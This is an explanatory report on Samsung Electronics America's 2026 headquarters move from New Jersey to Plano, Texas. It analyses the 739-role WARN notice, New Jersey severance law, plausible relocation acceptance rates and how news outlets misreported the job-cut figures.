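# Samsung's 2026 US job cuts and its headquarters move from New Jersey to Texas

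## What Samsung announced and which part of the company it concerns

Samsung Electronics America (SEA) is the arm of the South Korean company Samsung Electronics that sells and markets phones, televisions, displays and household appliances in the United States. On 19 July 2026, Reuters reported that SEA had cut jobs, mainly in New Jersey and Texas, as it prepared to move its headquarters from Englewood Cliffs, New Jersey, to Plano, a suburb of Dallas. The story, which appeared as ARY News' *Samsung cuts US jobs, offers relocations ahead of HQ move* (2026), said that 739 New Jersey roles were "affected" by the move and that most of the employees in those roles had received offers to relocate. It also reported about 100 dismissals in Plano, based on the account of one worker who had lost a job. SEA had notified some employees on 30 June of an "enterprise-wide reduction-in-force", meaning the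 permanent removal of positions across the unit.

Samsung confirmed the headquarters move at the start of June, and Reuters published the first account of the job losses seven weeks later.

### Chips, consumer products and SEA

Samsung Electronics has two main divisions. The chip division, Device Solutions (DS), makes memory and other chips. The consumer division, Device eXperience (DX), makes televisions, appliances and, through its mobile business (MX), phones, tablets and wearables. SEA sells DX's products in the US. It has no role in the chip business, according to Reuters' July story and a separate Reuters report on the layoff notice, which the Philippine broadcaster DZRH carried.

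In the quarterly results Samsung published on 30 July, chips made it the world's most profitable company while its device business lost money (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*). The same day, Samsung said it would start building a second chip plant in Taylor, Texas, before the end of the year. That expansion is in the chip business, which is separate from the business cutting jobs in Texas.

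Samsung's chip plants are in Austin and nearby Taylor, Texas. It has made chips in Austin since 1996, according to CoStar News' *Samsung ditches New Jersey HQ for Texas, fueling tax policy debate*. The first Taylor plant was reportedly getting ready for trial production in November 2026 (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung Texas plant could enter trial chip production by next month*). Chipmaking has its own American subsidiary, Samsung Austin Semiconductor. A senior vice-president of that subsidiary said in December that Samsung had sites for 11 chip plants in the United States (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics says it has sites for 11 semiconductor fabs in US*).

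The chip workers also inflate any comparison with Samsung's total American workforce. Samsung Electronics had 11,770 employees in the United States at the end of 2025, according to Reuters, and that number includes them. SEA's two big offices had roughly 1,200 people in New Jersey and something over 1,000 in North Texas, so together they made up about a fifth of the total. (SEA has some staff elsewhere in the country, so its true share is a little higher.)

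Samsung SDS America, an IT services affiliate of Samsung, is also a separate company from SEA. The two are easy to confuse because Samsung SDS America has offices in Ridgefield Park, the New Jersey town that SEA left in 2025, and was also moving its headquarters in 2026. It also filed a notice under New Jersey law that summer, covering 179 roles. Samsung told Reuters that those changes came from the affiliate's own relocation and had nothing to do with layoffs or restructuring. Whether or not that is accurate, the 179 roles are not SEA jobs and should not be counted as such.

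### Forty years in New Jersey, seven in Plano

Samsung arrived in Bergen County, in north-eastern New Jersey, in 1985 and operated in Ridgefield Park from 1992, according to *Gottheimer Celebrates Samsung's New Offices in North Jersey* (2025), a press release from the office of the local congressman, Josh Gottheimer. Samsung's last headquarters in the town, about 232,000 square feet at 85 Challenger Road, dated only from 2010, CoStar News reported in 2024.

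That year the consumer goods company Unilever decided to move its American headquarters from 700 Sylvan Avenue in Englewood Cliffs, a few miles away, to Hoboken. Within days Samsung confirmed that it would take over the building, according to *Samsung heading for new HQ in Bergen County* (Perry, 2024). Samsung held the grand opening on 22 September 2025. The lieutenant governor, a US senator, two congressmen and several mayors attended, as did Yoonie Joung, the chief executive of Samsung Electronics North America. Gottheimer's office said about 1,200 people worked there.

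Rutgers Bloustein School's *These factors may have affected Samsung's choice to leave NJ for Texas* (2026), a republished NorthJersey.com article, describes the Englewood Cliffs headquarters as a 312,000-square-foot space with a cafeteria, a fitness centre, a grocery store and an arcade. Other outlets give the size as 325,000 square feet, and CoStar's property data shows Samsung leasing roughly 270,000. Unilever still owns the building, so Samsung is a tenant with no campus to sell. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority said that Samsung had received no state incentives for the move to Englewood Cliffs, according to The Press Group's *Samsung to move U.S. headquarters from Englewood Cliffs to Texas*.

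The Plano office is older than the New Jersey office it is replacing. In April 2018 SEA announced that it would gather its North Texas staff in a 216,000-square-foot building at Legacy Central, a redeveloped office park that was once the headquarters of Texas Instruments, and that it planned to move in early in 2019. Area Development's *Samsung Electronics America Relocates Divisions to Plano, Texas* (2018) counted more than 1,000 people from offices in Richardson and Plano, working in customer care, mobile, and mobile research and engineering. Loria's *Samsung to Relocate Texas HQ to Plano* gave about 1,300, all from Richardson. By either count, North Texas already had SEA's second-largest workforce in the country.

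Samsung kept adding to the site. It opened a centre for its network equipment business there in 2023, as Dallas Innovates reported, and by June 2026 it had more than 400,000 square feet in two buildings, according to CoStar. Samsung rents these buildings from Regent Properties, which owns the park and whose chief executive told CoStar that his firm was "happy and proud to be Samsung's landlord". Cooke's *Samsung goes to the suburbs* incorrectly describes Samsung as their owner.

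The move merges the New Jersey office into an existing Texas office of about the same size, which already housed much of Samsung's American phone business. This makes it more likely that combining the two staffs would duplicate some jobs, though none of the published accounts lists the functions that overlapped.

### From the staff message to the confirmation

Samsung told employees of the decision on Friday 29 May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). That was eight months and a week after the ribbon-cutting. Cooke, citing the New Jersey news site NJ.com, gave the same date and said a second message, probably with details of layoffs, would follow within the week. The reduction-in-force notice that Reuters later saw went out on 30 June.

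The plan first became public in South Korea on Monday 1 June, when the news agency Yonhap reported it, citing unnamed industry officials. Bloomberg's *Samsung to Move Its US Headquarters to Texas From NJ* (2026) relayed the report at 6:01 UTC (2:01 a.m. in New Jersey). Yonhap reported that about 1,000 people worked in Englewood Cliffs and that most of them would probably move to Plano. Burd, who covers New Jersey property for the news site RE-NJ, collected similar reports from other Korean outlets, some of which said that a small number of employees would stay in New Jersey to support local operations.

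Burd also quoted an unnamed company official who had told the Korea Times that Samsung would "finalize plans for headquarters operations and workforce allocation" after a thorough review. If the official was right, Samsung had chosen the destination and the deadline before deciding which jobs would move, and the early reports that most people would transfer could only have been forecasts.

Sources differ by a day on when Samsung confirmed the move. Fazelpoor (2026), in *Samsung moving US headquarters from New Jersey to Texas* for the business publication NJBIZ, dates the confirmation to 1 June. CoStar received Samsung's email on Tuesday 2 June. Both outlets quote the same text, and Quartz reports a public statement on Monday and a confirmation on Tuesday, so the most likely explanation is that Samsung sent one statement to different newsrooms over two days. In the statement, Samsung called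 the move part of a "business transformation", said it expected to finish by the end of 2026, and warned that the changes would affect staff, without saying how many.

Reports differ on how many people worked at the New Jersey office. Most June reports gave a figure of about 1,000, while NorthJersey.com used the 1,200 from the opening ceremony. The office may have shrunk over the winter, or one of the figures may have been rounded. Samsung's published statements don't resolve the difference, which affects what share of the office the 739 roles represent.

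### How far the move had got by December 2026

Less than a month before Samsung's own deadline, no news outlet appears to have reported a completed move, a new tenant for the Englewood Cliffs building, or an incentive from Plano or the state of Texas. In June, a Plano spokesperson told CoStar that the project was "still in its early phase" and declined to say more about incentives.

The latest record of the move dates from 13 August 2026, when the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which reviews building plans for disabled access, registered a project at a facility called "Samsung HQ Plano". Its *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) describes an office remodel "to relocate private offices and workstations", due to run from 1 September to 1 October. The street address on the form appears to be a mistake, since it matches the design firm's address in neighbouring Addison.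 The project name, "LC2 Samsung Office Renovation", fits the second building at Legacy Central.

It was a very small job. The table compares it with three earlier Samsung projects in Plano, listed on the department's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2020) and the equivalent pages for 2021 and 2025.

| Registered | Work | Planned dates | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2020 | Renovation of offices for SEA | May to September 2020 | $9,275,000 |
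| October 2021 | Expansion of Samsung's existing space | November 2021 to June 2022 | $10,683,925 |
| May 2025 | Conversion of 9,811 square feet into a showroom with warehouse | June to July 2025 | $500,000 |
| August 2026 | Remodel of 2,500 square feet of offices | September to October 2026 | $75,000 |

The modest remodel in the last row fits a large transfer from New Jersey about as well as a small one, because Samsung could probably have taken in several hundred people at Plano by moving furniture. On CoStar's figures, it had around 400 square feet per employee there, against about 225 in Englewood Cliffs if 1,200 people worked there. If all 1,200 had moved to Texas and nobody in Plano had left, the combined staff would still have had about 180 square feet each, which is tighter than Englewood Cliffs but possible. These numbers are rough, and some of the Plano space is showroom and equipment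 rather than desks. The registration gives only planned dates, so it doesn't show whether the work finished on time.

In July, Boyd reported in *JLL Snares Listing for Legacy Central Office Campus* that three of Legacy Central's buildings were for sale, fully let, with Samsung among the tenants. JLL, the property broker, had last updated its listing, *Legacy Central 1-3*, on 8 May, three weeks before Samsung told its staff of its decision, so the sale was not a response to it. It is unclear how much of the new headquarters the sale covers. Loria placed Samsung's original lease in Building 4, which is not in the listing, but state registrations from 2020 onwards put Samsung in the second building, which apparently is.

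Samsung's exit will be the second departure from 700 Sylvan Avenue, New Jersey, in two years. Samsung had announced no plans for the campus when The Press Group covered the move, and Unilever did not answer CoStar's request for comment. By 3 June, the mayor of Englewood Cliffs, Mark Park, was reassuring investors (Fazelpoor, 2026, *Englewood Cliffs mayor touts borough after Samsung exit*). He told NJBIZ that the building remained one of the best office locations in the region. The borough has some reason to care who moves in next, since the site brought in about $720,000 in property tax in 2026, according to NorthJersey.com.

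Samsung's web page *Connected Experience Center* lists a showroom for business customers at 700 Sylvan Avenue, open on weekdays by appointment. The page has no date. The showroom may be part of the small operation that Samsung was expected to keep in New Jersey, according to the Korean reports, or Samsung may not have taken the page down yet.

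## The layoff notice and how many jobs it can mean

The number 739 comes from a WARN notice, the advance warning that large American employers must give before they close a site or lay off many people at once. Jin (2026) reviewed the notice and reported it for Reuters in *Samsung Electronics America to reduce workforce by 739 in New Jersey*. The figure is closer to a count of people who might lose their jobs than to the headline's count of jobs SEA was cutting. An employer files a WARN notice before it knows who will leave, and an employer moving out of state has good legal reasons to list people it has offered work at the new site.

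### What triggers a notice

Two laws apply in Englewood Cliffs. The federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, or WARN Act, requires employers to give 60 days' written notice to employees, the state and the local government before a "plant closing" or a "mass layoff". Closing a site, including an office, or one distinct unit within it requires notice if at least 50 full-time employees there lose their jobs within 30 days. A layoff without a closure requires notice if it affects at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's staff, or at least 500 people whatever their share.

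New Jersey has had its own statute since 2007, and it is stricter. The state toughened it in January 2020 with the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning certain plant closings, transfers, and mass layoffs*, but the changes did not take effect for more than three years. Lawmakers had tied their start to the end of the governor's pandemic emergency order. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning mass layoffs and severance requirements* (2022) removed that condition. According to the law firm Littler (2023), the new rules cover any termination that takes effect on or after 10 April 2023.

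| | Federal WARN Act | New Jersey law since April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers covered | 100 or more employees, generally leaving out part-timers | 100 or more employees anywhere in the US, part-timers included |
| Length of notice | 60 days | 90 days |
| Size of a layoff without a closure | 50 people and a third of the site, or 500 people | 50 people |
| Size of a closure or transfer | 50 people | 50 people |
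| Area for counting losses | A single site | All the employer's sites in the state |
| Mandatory severance | None | A week's pay for each full year of service, plus four weeks if notice is short |
| Offer of a job at a distant site | Takes the worker off the count only if he or she accepts in time | Takes the worker off the count only if the site is in New Jersey and within 50 miles |

The row on area matters for employers with offices in several places. *New Jersey Approves Greater Protections For Employee Mass Layoffs*, a guide from another law firm, Fisher Phillips, gives the example of 20 dismissals in Newark and 30 in Atlantic City, which together reach the threshold of 50.

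The rest of this section assumes that New Jersey's statute covers SEA's new headquarters in Englewood Cliffs, although SEA had been there for less than a year. The statute defines an "establishment" as a place of employment that the employer has operated for more than three years, so a narrow reading would exclude the headquarters. But the same definition allows an establishment to be a group of locations anywhere in New Jersey, and both law firms take the three years to mean the employer's time in the state. Samsung has been in New Jersey since 1985, so the law applies on their reading.

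No government office checks the number in a notice. On its page *File a WARN Notice*, the New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development says it can't enforce the state law. It provides the form and sends a team to help the workers. An employer can change or withdraw a notice by sending the department a letter. The US Department of Labor can't enforce the federal act either, so a worker who thinks an employer broke it has to go to court. The 739 figure is therefore SEA's own estimate from early summer, and SEA could have revised it since.

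### Why the list can include people with job offers

When an employer relocates, an employee does not suffer an "employment loss" under federal law if the employer offers a transfer to a site within reasonable commuting distance. Plano is about 1,400 miles from Englewood Cliffs, so SEA's offers fall under a second rule, which covers transfers to any distance. Under that rule, an offer prevents an employment loss only if the worker accepts it within 30 days of the offer or of the closing, whichever is later.

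Suppose SEA closes the New Jersey office on 31 December 2026. For the purposes of the federal act, an employee could accept a transfer as late as 30 January 2027, although SEA may well have set an earlier deadline. If SEA had waited for everyone's answer before giving notice, it would have been too late to give 60 days' warning to those who said no. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, states that employers are "well advised to provide 60-day advance notice as part of the transfer offer". A company that follows this advice sends a layoff notice and a job offer to the same person at the same time.

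New Jersey's law goes further. It exempts only offers of the same or an equivalent job within the state and no more than 50 miles away, so an offer in Texas never qualifies. Someone who accepts and moves without a break in employment has not been laid off in the ordinary sense and probably doesn't count as a termination in the end, but someone who refuses probably does. SEA could argue that refusing is a "voluntary departure", which the law excludes. That argument looks weak, because if refusing any offer were voluntary, the law wouldn't need an exception for nearby jobs.

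The State of New Jersey's *2024 WARN Notices* (2024) lists the company, city, month, effective date and "Workforce Affected", but has no column for relocation offers, so it omits any details the employer had about them. Someone SEA dismissed outright and someone who later moved to Plano on full pay would each add one to the "Workforce Affected" figure.

The 2024 list also has two entries that make useful comparisons. SEA itself gave notice for 125 workers in Ridgefield Park that September, while it was preparing to move to Englewood Cliffs, a few miles away. Two months later Unilever gave notice for 149 at Englewood Cliffs, the site it was leaving for Hoboken. Both companies were moving a short way within New Jersey, so neither had to count people to whom it had offered the same job at the new address. The 125 is thus likely to be mostly real dismissals, in a way that the 739 is not. (The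 list gives no reasons for either notice, and some of those cuts may have had nothing to do with moving.)

Some evidence suggests that SEA did not simply list everybody. J. J. Keller Compliance Network, which publishes guidance for employers, quotes the preamble to the federal regulations: "it is not appropriate for an employer to provide blanket notice to workers." The list of 739 also left out 461 people if the New Jersey office had 1,200, or about 260 if it had about 1,000, the figure The Press Group and others used.

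It is unclear who these people were. According to the Korean reports in June, only a small number of staff would stay behind. Some may have been field staff who work elsewhere in the state, and SEA may have planned a later notice for others. Or they may already have agreed to move to Texas. SEA told its staff about the move on 29 May, a month before the reduction-in-force notice, and an employer doesn't have to give notice to someone who has accepted a transfer. If that explains much of the gap, the 739 excludes the people most willing to move, and a smaller share of the 739 than of the whole office will eventually go to Plano.

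### What a dismissed worker is owed

New Jersey is unusual in making severance pay compulsory. Take a hypothetical SEA marketing manager in Englewood Cliffs who earns $104,000 a year, or $2,000 a week, and who has worked there for eight years and ten months. The law counts full years only:

8 weeks × $2,000 = $16,000

If SEA gave this manager 60 days' notice, enough for the federal act but 30 days short of the state's requirement, it would owe four more weeks:

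$16,000 + (4 × $2,000) = $24,000

The weekly rate is the employee's final pay or the average over the last three years, whichever is higher. If SEA's severance plan pays more than the statute requires, the employee receives only the larger amount. Companies often make severance conditional on a promise not to sue, but in New Jersey an employee can't sign away the statutory payment unless the state labour commissioner or a court approves.

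A colleague in Plano with the same salary and service would have no legal right to severance. The federal act requires only notice, with up to 60 days' back pay if the employer fails to give it, and Texas has no equivalent law.

These rules give SEA a financial reason to list a New Jersey employee when in doubt. Wrongly leaving the manager off would cost it an extra $8,000, while listing someone who then moves to Texas costs nothing in severance. The Next Web's *Samsung cuts 739 New Jersey jobs* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed the severance for people who chose not to move or how many it expected to accept the move.

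### When the dismissals could begin

The effective date of SEA's notice is not publicly known. Jin's report does not give one, and an early version of the State of New Jersey's *2026 WARN Notices* (2026) has no Samsung entry because its latest notices date from November 2025, about seven months before SEA's. If SEA gave notice on 30 June, the 90-day notice period would make 28 September 2026 the earliest permitted termination date. Under the federal act alone, it would have been 29 August.

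The starting point for that calculation is itself uncertain. The Next Web reported that all 739 people received notice on 30 June, but the underlying Reuters story in ARY News reported only that SEA had notified "some employees" of a reduction in force that day, and did not tie the date to the 739. A count by a New Jersey radio station helps a little. Vogt (2026), in *New Jersey layoffs keep climbing*, found at least 684 layoffs announced in the state in the first six days of July. This is fewer than 739, so the July total can't have included SEA's notice. Either SEA's notice carried a June date or nobody outside the state government had yet seen it. (Vogt's headline does mention Samsung, but the story's location tags include Ridgefield Park and not Englewood Cliffs, which points to Samsung SDS America.)

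SEA's 2024 notice may indicate how it timed the 2026 cuts. The state posted that notice in September, for terminations from 26 to 31 December. Ninety days before 26 December is 27 September, so SEA seems to have given the required notice with few days to spare and timed the departures for the end of the year. It may have done the same in 2026, since it planned to finish the move by the end of that year. It could also have spread the departures out. One notice on the 2024 list, from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, covers 117 workers and 18 dates over more than a year.

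By mid-July, well before 28 September, some workers had said they had been let go. SEA may still have followed the law, because an employer can stop giving someone work and keep paying them until the notice period ends, or it can pay the extra four weeks.

### From 739 to "more than 800"

The headline figure of over 800 adds the New Jersey notice to the Plano dismissals. *Samsung layoffs* (2026), a story on the website ChinaTechNews, is typical. Its headline includes "Over 800 US workers affected", and its text lists 739 positions in New Jersey and around 100 employees in Plano, about 839 in total. "Affected" is accurate for this total, but "layoffs" in the same headline is not, because many of the New Jersey employees had offers to relocate, according to the story.

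The sum combines SEA's forecast of affected roles, from a legal document, with one dismissed worker's estimate of how many people in Plano had already lost their jobs. The total is only an upper limit on how many people in these two groups could have lost work.

Some accounts also include the 179 roles at Samsung SDS America. The Next Web lists them as evidence that "New Jersey is not the only site affected", although Ridgefield Park is in New Jersey. Adding them would bring the total to 1,018, but they are not SEA jobs. Reuters reported that those roles "could be cut". If the affiliate's new headquarters is outside New Jersey or more than 50 miles away, the 179 may well include people with job offers, as SEA's 739 does.

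The 739 people would be 62% of SEA's New Jersey staff if it had 1,200 people there and 74% if it had 1,000. Samsung told Reuters that a majority of those affected had received relocation offers, and it rejected the word "layoffs" for the changes. A majority of 739 is at least 370, so at most 369 people had no offer. The number without an offer could be far lower, since 90% would also be a majority.

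The number of people who lose their jobs then depends on how many accept. Everyone without an offer leaves, and so does everyone who turns one down:

people leaving = 739 − (offers × share who accept)

The table shows this calculation for three possible numbers of offers. The first is the minimum consistent with Samsung's statement, and the other two are illustrations.

| Share who accept | 370 offers | 550 offers | 700 offers |
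| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 702 | 684 | 669 |
| 40% | 591 | 519 | 459 |
| 70% | 480 | 354 | 249 |
| 100% | 369 | 189 | 39 |

Adding about 100 for Plano gives the total for both states. The headline figure of more than 800 is a correct count of lost jobs only if hardly anyone moved. With 370 offers, the total would fall to 800 or below once 39 people had accepted. Over most of the table, the acceptance rate affects the total more than the number of offers does, and Samsung has not disclosed that rate.

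### Whether Plano needed a notice

None of the reports of the Plano dismissals mentions a WARN notice in Texas, which is consistent with a layoff of 100 people there. If nothing closes, the federal rule requires a notice only when a layoff affects at least 50 people and a third of the site's staff. SEA had more than 1,000 people in North Texas by one count from 2018 and about 1,300 by another, so 100 dismissals would be about 8% to 10% of the staff. SEA could have dismissed more than 300 people there before the rule required a notice. A layoff of 100 would have required one only if the Plano office employed about 300 people or fewer.

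Two exceptions could change the answer. If SEA shut down a distinct unit in Plano and at least 50 of the dismissals came from it, that would legally count as a plant closing, which has no one-third test. The worker's account mentions people from the mobile business among others, which sounds more like cuts across several teams, but it gives too little detail to be sure. Employers must also add together smaller rounds of dismissals within any 90 days unless the rounds have separate causes, so a second and third round in the summer could in principle have brought the total up to a third of the staff, but only if those rounds were large.

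So Samsung could have dismissed 100 people in Plano without leaving any public record. The lack of a Texas notice isn't evidence for or against the worker's figure, since 40 or 250 dismissals could also have gone without one. A cut of 100 would have required a notice in New Jersey, where 50 terminations are enough regardless of the office's size.

### How many people follow an office that moves

Two earlier long-distance moves by US government agencies give some idea of how many SEA employees might agree to relocate. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture told staff at two research agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, to move from Washington to the Kansas City area. By the department's count that July, 145 of about 395 had agreed, or 37%. At about the same time, the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, moved its headquarters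 from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, and sent many other posts to offices across the West. The Interior Department later reported that it had moved 328 positions out of Washington and that 41 of the people affected (13%) had relocated, three of them to Grand Junction.

These figures are probably too low for Samsung. Many of the federal employees believed the government wanted them to resign, and those who stayed in Washington could look for work at another agency and keep their federal pensions. Grand Junction is also a small city with few other employers in the same field, whereas an SEA employee who moves to Plano and later loses the job can look for another in one of the country's largest labour markets.

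Carmakers are a closer match. When Nissan moved its American headquarters from the Los Angeles area to the Nashville area in 2006, about 42% of the staff reportedly went. When Toyota left the same part of California for Plano itself, about 70% reportedly did. But Toyota announced its move in 2014 and opened the new campus in 2017, so families had three years to sell a house or let their children finish school. SEA gave its employees seven months, which is closer to Nissan's timetable.

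Samsung also differs from all four in that it didn't make an offer to everyone on the list. If it chose the people it most wanted to keep, they may have had better terms and more reason to go, but they may also have had the best chance of finding another job around New York. Employees who had seen colleagues in Plano lose their jobs that same summer also had reason to wonder how safe a job there would be.

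An acceptance rate of 30% to 60% seems reasonable, though this is a judgement based on a handful of dissimilar cases. With 550 offers, that rate would mean about 410 to 575 of the 739 people lost their jobs. Allowing for 370 to 700 offers widens the range to roughly 320 to 630. Including Plano, the total would be about 420 to 730, a large cut for a unit of this size but still smaller than the headline figures. The upper half of the range is more likely if many of the people most willing to move had accepted before SEA drew up its list.

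The number of positions eliminated could be even smaller. If an employee declines to move and SEA hires a replacement in Texas, the employee loses a job but SEA's total number of jobs stays the same. If SEA intended to keep every position for which it offered relocation, it planned to eliminate at most 369 of the 739, or about 470 including Plano. This makes little difference to New Jersey, which loses any role that moves to Texas whether or not the employee moves with it.

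## What Samsung, its internal documents and its workers said

Samsung knows how many people SEA dismissed but has not published the number. Over seven weeks, Samsung went from saying publicly that it was "optimizing parts of the organization" to confirming that some people had lost their jobs. SEA used plainer language with its staff, and a few dozen workers described their departures online or to Reuters. These sources leave little doubt that SEA made permanent cuts in both New Jersey and Texas, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people it cut.

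### Samsung's public statements

| Date in 2026 | How Samsung described the changes | Dismissals | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 June | A "business transformation", including the move and "optimizing parts of the organization" | An "impact on our people", with support for those affected | None |
| 17 July | "Changes in our workforce structure" that the move might cause | Incorrect to call the changes layoffs; most affected staff in New Jersey had relocation offers | None |
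| 19 July | Effects of the move, with no broad global restructuring of the consumer business | A majority had relocation offers, and others had lost their jobs | 739 affected roles |

Fazelpoor printed the fullest version of the June statement, and the NorthJersey.com article on the Rutgers Bloustein School site named the spokesperson as Chris Langlois. In June, Samsung presented the move and the "optimizing" as two parts of one plan. In July, it presented the workforce changes as a result of the move, citing employees who were unable to relocate and functions it was "optimizing". The June version fits the evidence better, because employees in Plano, who did not have to relocate, also lost their jobs.

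Samsung did not use the word "layoffs" in June, but some outlets did. JBizNews' *New Jersey’s 11.5% Corporate Tax Pushes Samsung to Texas* (2026) said the company had "acknowledged that layoffs are coming", based only on the "optimizing" sentence. The article also said, as other reports did not, that SEA gave staff two weeks from the late-May announcement to say whether they were willing to relocate, and promised details on individual jobs by the end of June.

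JBizNews cites no source for this, so it is weak evidence. But the article appeared in June, before Reuters revealed that SEA had sent notices on the 30th, so it was right about the timing. If it was also right about the two weeks, SEA had a first set of answers by about 12 June and could have used them to draw up the list of 739. That would support the idea that SEA left some of the people most willing to move off the list. However, people who said yes in June had not yet accepted a formal offer, and some may have changed their minds.

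The sharpest conflict is between Samsung's two July statements to Reuters. On Friday 17 July, Samsung said it was incorrect to characterise the changes as layoffs, as Jin reported. On Sunday it said some of the affected people had lost their jobs. Reuters paraphrased both remarks, so Samsung's exact words are not public. On Friday it may have meant that "layoffs" was the wrong word for the changes as a whole because most of the people had offers, which would be a fair objection to a headline about 739 layoffs. If it meant that nobody had been laid off, its Sunday statement contradicts that.

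Samsung has an obvious interest in avoiding the word "layoffs" less than a year after politicians helped it open the New Jersey office. Its admission that it dismissed people is therefore more credible than its denial of layoffs. "A majority" is also a rather odd choice of words, because if nearly everyone on the list had an offer, Samsung could have helped its case by saying so. The vagueness is some reason to think that the share is well short of 100%, although companies often withhold such figures out of habit.

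Samsung said that no "broad, global restructuring" of its consumer product business was "currently" under way. That statement could be true even if the company was restructuring its American unit or considering something larger for later.

Insiders and the company also differed in 2024, when sources described a "global mandate" on job cuts, according to a report on the Indian news site ThePrint. One source said that as many as 1,000 people might have to leave Samsung's Indian unit, which employed about 25,000. Samsung replied that it had no specific targets and that the plans did not affect production staff. This reply did not contradict the sources, because Samsung could have issued a general order to cut jobs without setting a target.

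Samsung may have clarified the 739 figure after 19 July. Digital Citizen's *Samsung US Headquarters Move Affects 739 Positions as Company Clarifies Layoff Figures* reports Samsung's explanation that state rules required it to report the jobs it was cutting and the jobs it was transferring as one total. The article does not quote Samsung directly, and the original statement has not been found, but the explanation matches New Jersey law. Neither the English-language nor the Korean press appears to have reported a newer statement about SEA's workforce by early December 2026.

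### The notice of 30 June

The strongest evidence of permanent cuts comes from SEA itself. In a notice of an "enterprise-wide reduction-in-force", SEA told staff that there were a "significant number of impacts", according to Reuters. SEA's management had direct knowledge of the cuts and was addressing people who would soon find out whether the message was true, so it had much less room to soften the news than a spokesperson talking to a reporter.

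Reuters quoted only those two phrases, and both are vague. "Impacts" is personnel jargon that could include employees offered relocation, as "affected" does in Samsung's public statements. "Significant" could mean 50 people or 500. Reuters saw the documents but wrote that it could not learn the precise extent of the layoffs, so the documents presumably gave no total.

The notice also makes Samsung's objection to "layoffs" harder to accept. SEA had been using "reduction-in-force" with its staff for 17 days when Samsung told Reuters that "layoffs" was incorrect. In older American usage, a layoff could be temporary, unlike a reduction in force. Nothing suggests that Samsung had this distinction in mind, and it would hardly have helped Samsung's case, since "reduction-in-force" is the harsher term.

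### What the workers could know

Reuters also found LinkedIn posts by more than 30 people who said they had lost their jobs or left SEA in the previous couple of weeks. They included senior sales and marketing staff in New Jersey and Texas, and a few people elsewhere in the country. They had little reason to invent a departure, since LinkedIn users generally post under their own names and former colleagues can correct them. But most were looking for work, which gave them a reason to describe their departure favorably, and some may have resigned rather than been laid off.

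The posts are good evidence that the departures were spread across the country, which fits the phrase "enterprise-wide". They are very weak evidence of the total, because 30 posts would mean about 90 departures if one departing worker in three posted, and about 300 if one in ten did. People in New Jersey whose jobs were due to end in December also had less reason to post in July.

The Plano figure of 100 is less well supported. It came from a laid-off worker who asked Reuters for anonymity because of the sensitivity of the matter. The worker knew first-hand about their own dismissal and probably about those of close colleagues. Reuters did not explain how the worker knew the total, which may have come from a manager, a group chat or asking around. Samsung has neither confirmed nor disputed the figure in its published statements.

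A dismissed worker may be angry with the company and inclined to believe a high number, and may have seen only part of the cuts. The wording also varies within a single copy of the story. *Samsung cuts U.S. jobs, offers relocations ahead of HQ move* (2026), a repost of CNBC's version, gives "at least 100" in its summary but "some 100" in its text, so 100 is a minimum in one and an estimate in the other. The text is the safer guide because it is closer to what the source apparently told Reuters. The Texas posts on LinkedIn support the claim that SEA dismissed people in the state, but not the number.

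The other worker Reuters cited, who still had a job at SEA, said colleagues feared more layoffs and a merger of the appliance, home entertainment and mobile divisions as Samsung concentrated on chips, according to the ARY News copy of the story. The remark is evidence of anxiety among staff, not of a plan, because an employee in an American sales unit is unlikely to know what executives in Seoul are planning. Samsung's statement about what was "currently" under way did not rule out a merger.

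### Which accounts fit together

Most of these accounts can be true at once. Suppose SEA had finance teams of ten in New Jersey and eight in Plano, and wanted a single team of twelve in Plano. It could keep six of the Plano staff, offer relocation to six people from New Jersey, and dismiss the remaining four in New Jersey and two in Plano.

In this hypothetical case, SEA would be both relocating and carrying out a reduction in force. It could truthfully say that most of the affected people in New Jersey had offers. It could also deny a global restructuring. The WARN notice would list all ten New Jersey jobs, and a newspaper that added the two Plano dismissals would report twelve job cuts. If everyone with an offer moved, only six people would lose their jobs.

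Three claims don't survive the comparison:

- Nobody was laid off. Samsung's Sunday statement and the 30 June notice both contradict this.
- SEA fired all 739 people. It can't have done so if most of them had offers to stay with the company.
- People lost their jobs only because they couldn't or wouldn't move. This fails for Plano, and probably for New Jersey as well, since Samsung distinguished the people with relocation offers from those it had dismissed.

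It is harder to tell whether the move caused the cuts. Duplicate jobs in the merged office could explain some dismissals, even in Plano. But a company may also merge its offices because it wants to shrink. Samsung's June statement is closer to the second explanation, but it is too vague to show which is right.

### How "affected" became "fired"

The confusion began with Reuters. In the headline of Jin's first story, it reported that SEA was reducing its workforce "by 739 in New Jersey". That is defensible as a count of jobs leaving New Jersey, but readers could easily take it to mean 739 dismissals. In its longer story, Reuters referred more carefully to "739 roles" that the move had "affected".

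Other outlets reported the number less carefully. Tilo (2026), in *Samsung Electronics America to cut over 700 roles amid move to Texas*, wrote that SEA "has cut more than 700 jobs" and had confirmed the cuts, but reported further down that most of those people had relocation offers. Hess (2026), in *Samsung to cut over 800 US jobs amid market headwinds*, described the combined total for both states as jobs Samsung was cutting.

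*Samsung fires hundreds of people from its US consumer electronics business* (Farooqui, 2026) contains the clearest error. According to its summary, Samsung confirmed that it "has let go 739 workers", but Samsung never did. Farooqui also writes that the company had dismissed around 60% of the staff at the site. That percentage covers all 739 people, so it counts everyone with a relocation offer as fired.

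Some outlets that repeated the Plano figure described its source vaguely or left it out. PhoneArena still attributed it to one anonymous employee who had lost a job. The Jerusalem Post's *Relocate or resign* cited only "a Samsung employee", and *Samsung layoffs* cited "a person familiar with the matter", which might suggest an executive with access to the numbers. Digital Citizen gave no source and assigned all 100 people to mobile operations, although Reuters had reported only that the group included mobile staff.

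Some outlets also changed the meaning of the 30 June notice. People Matters, a publication for personnel managers, presented the "significant number of impacts" as something the company had acknowledged, although the phrase came from internal documents. PhoneArena changed it to a "significant impact", which no longer refers to a number of people. Digital Citizen reported that the notice had described the move itself as a reduction in force, which would imply that everyone in the move lost a job. Reuters' account does not equate the two.

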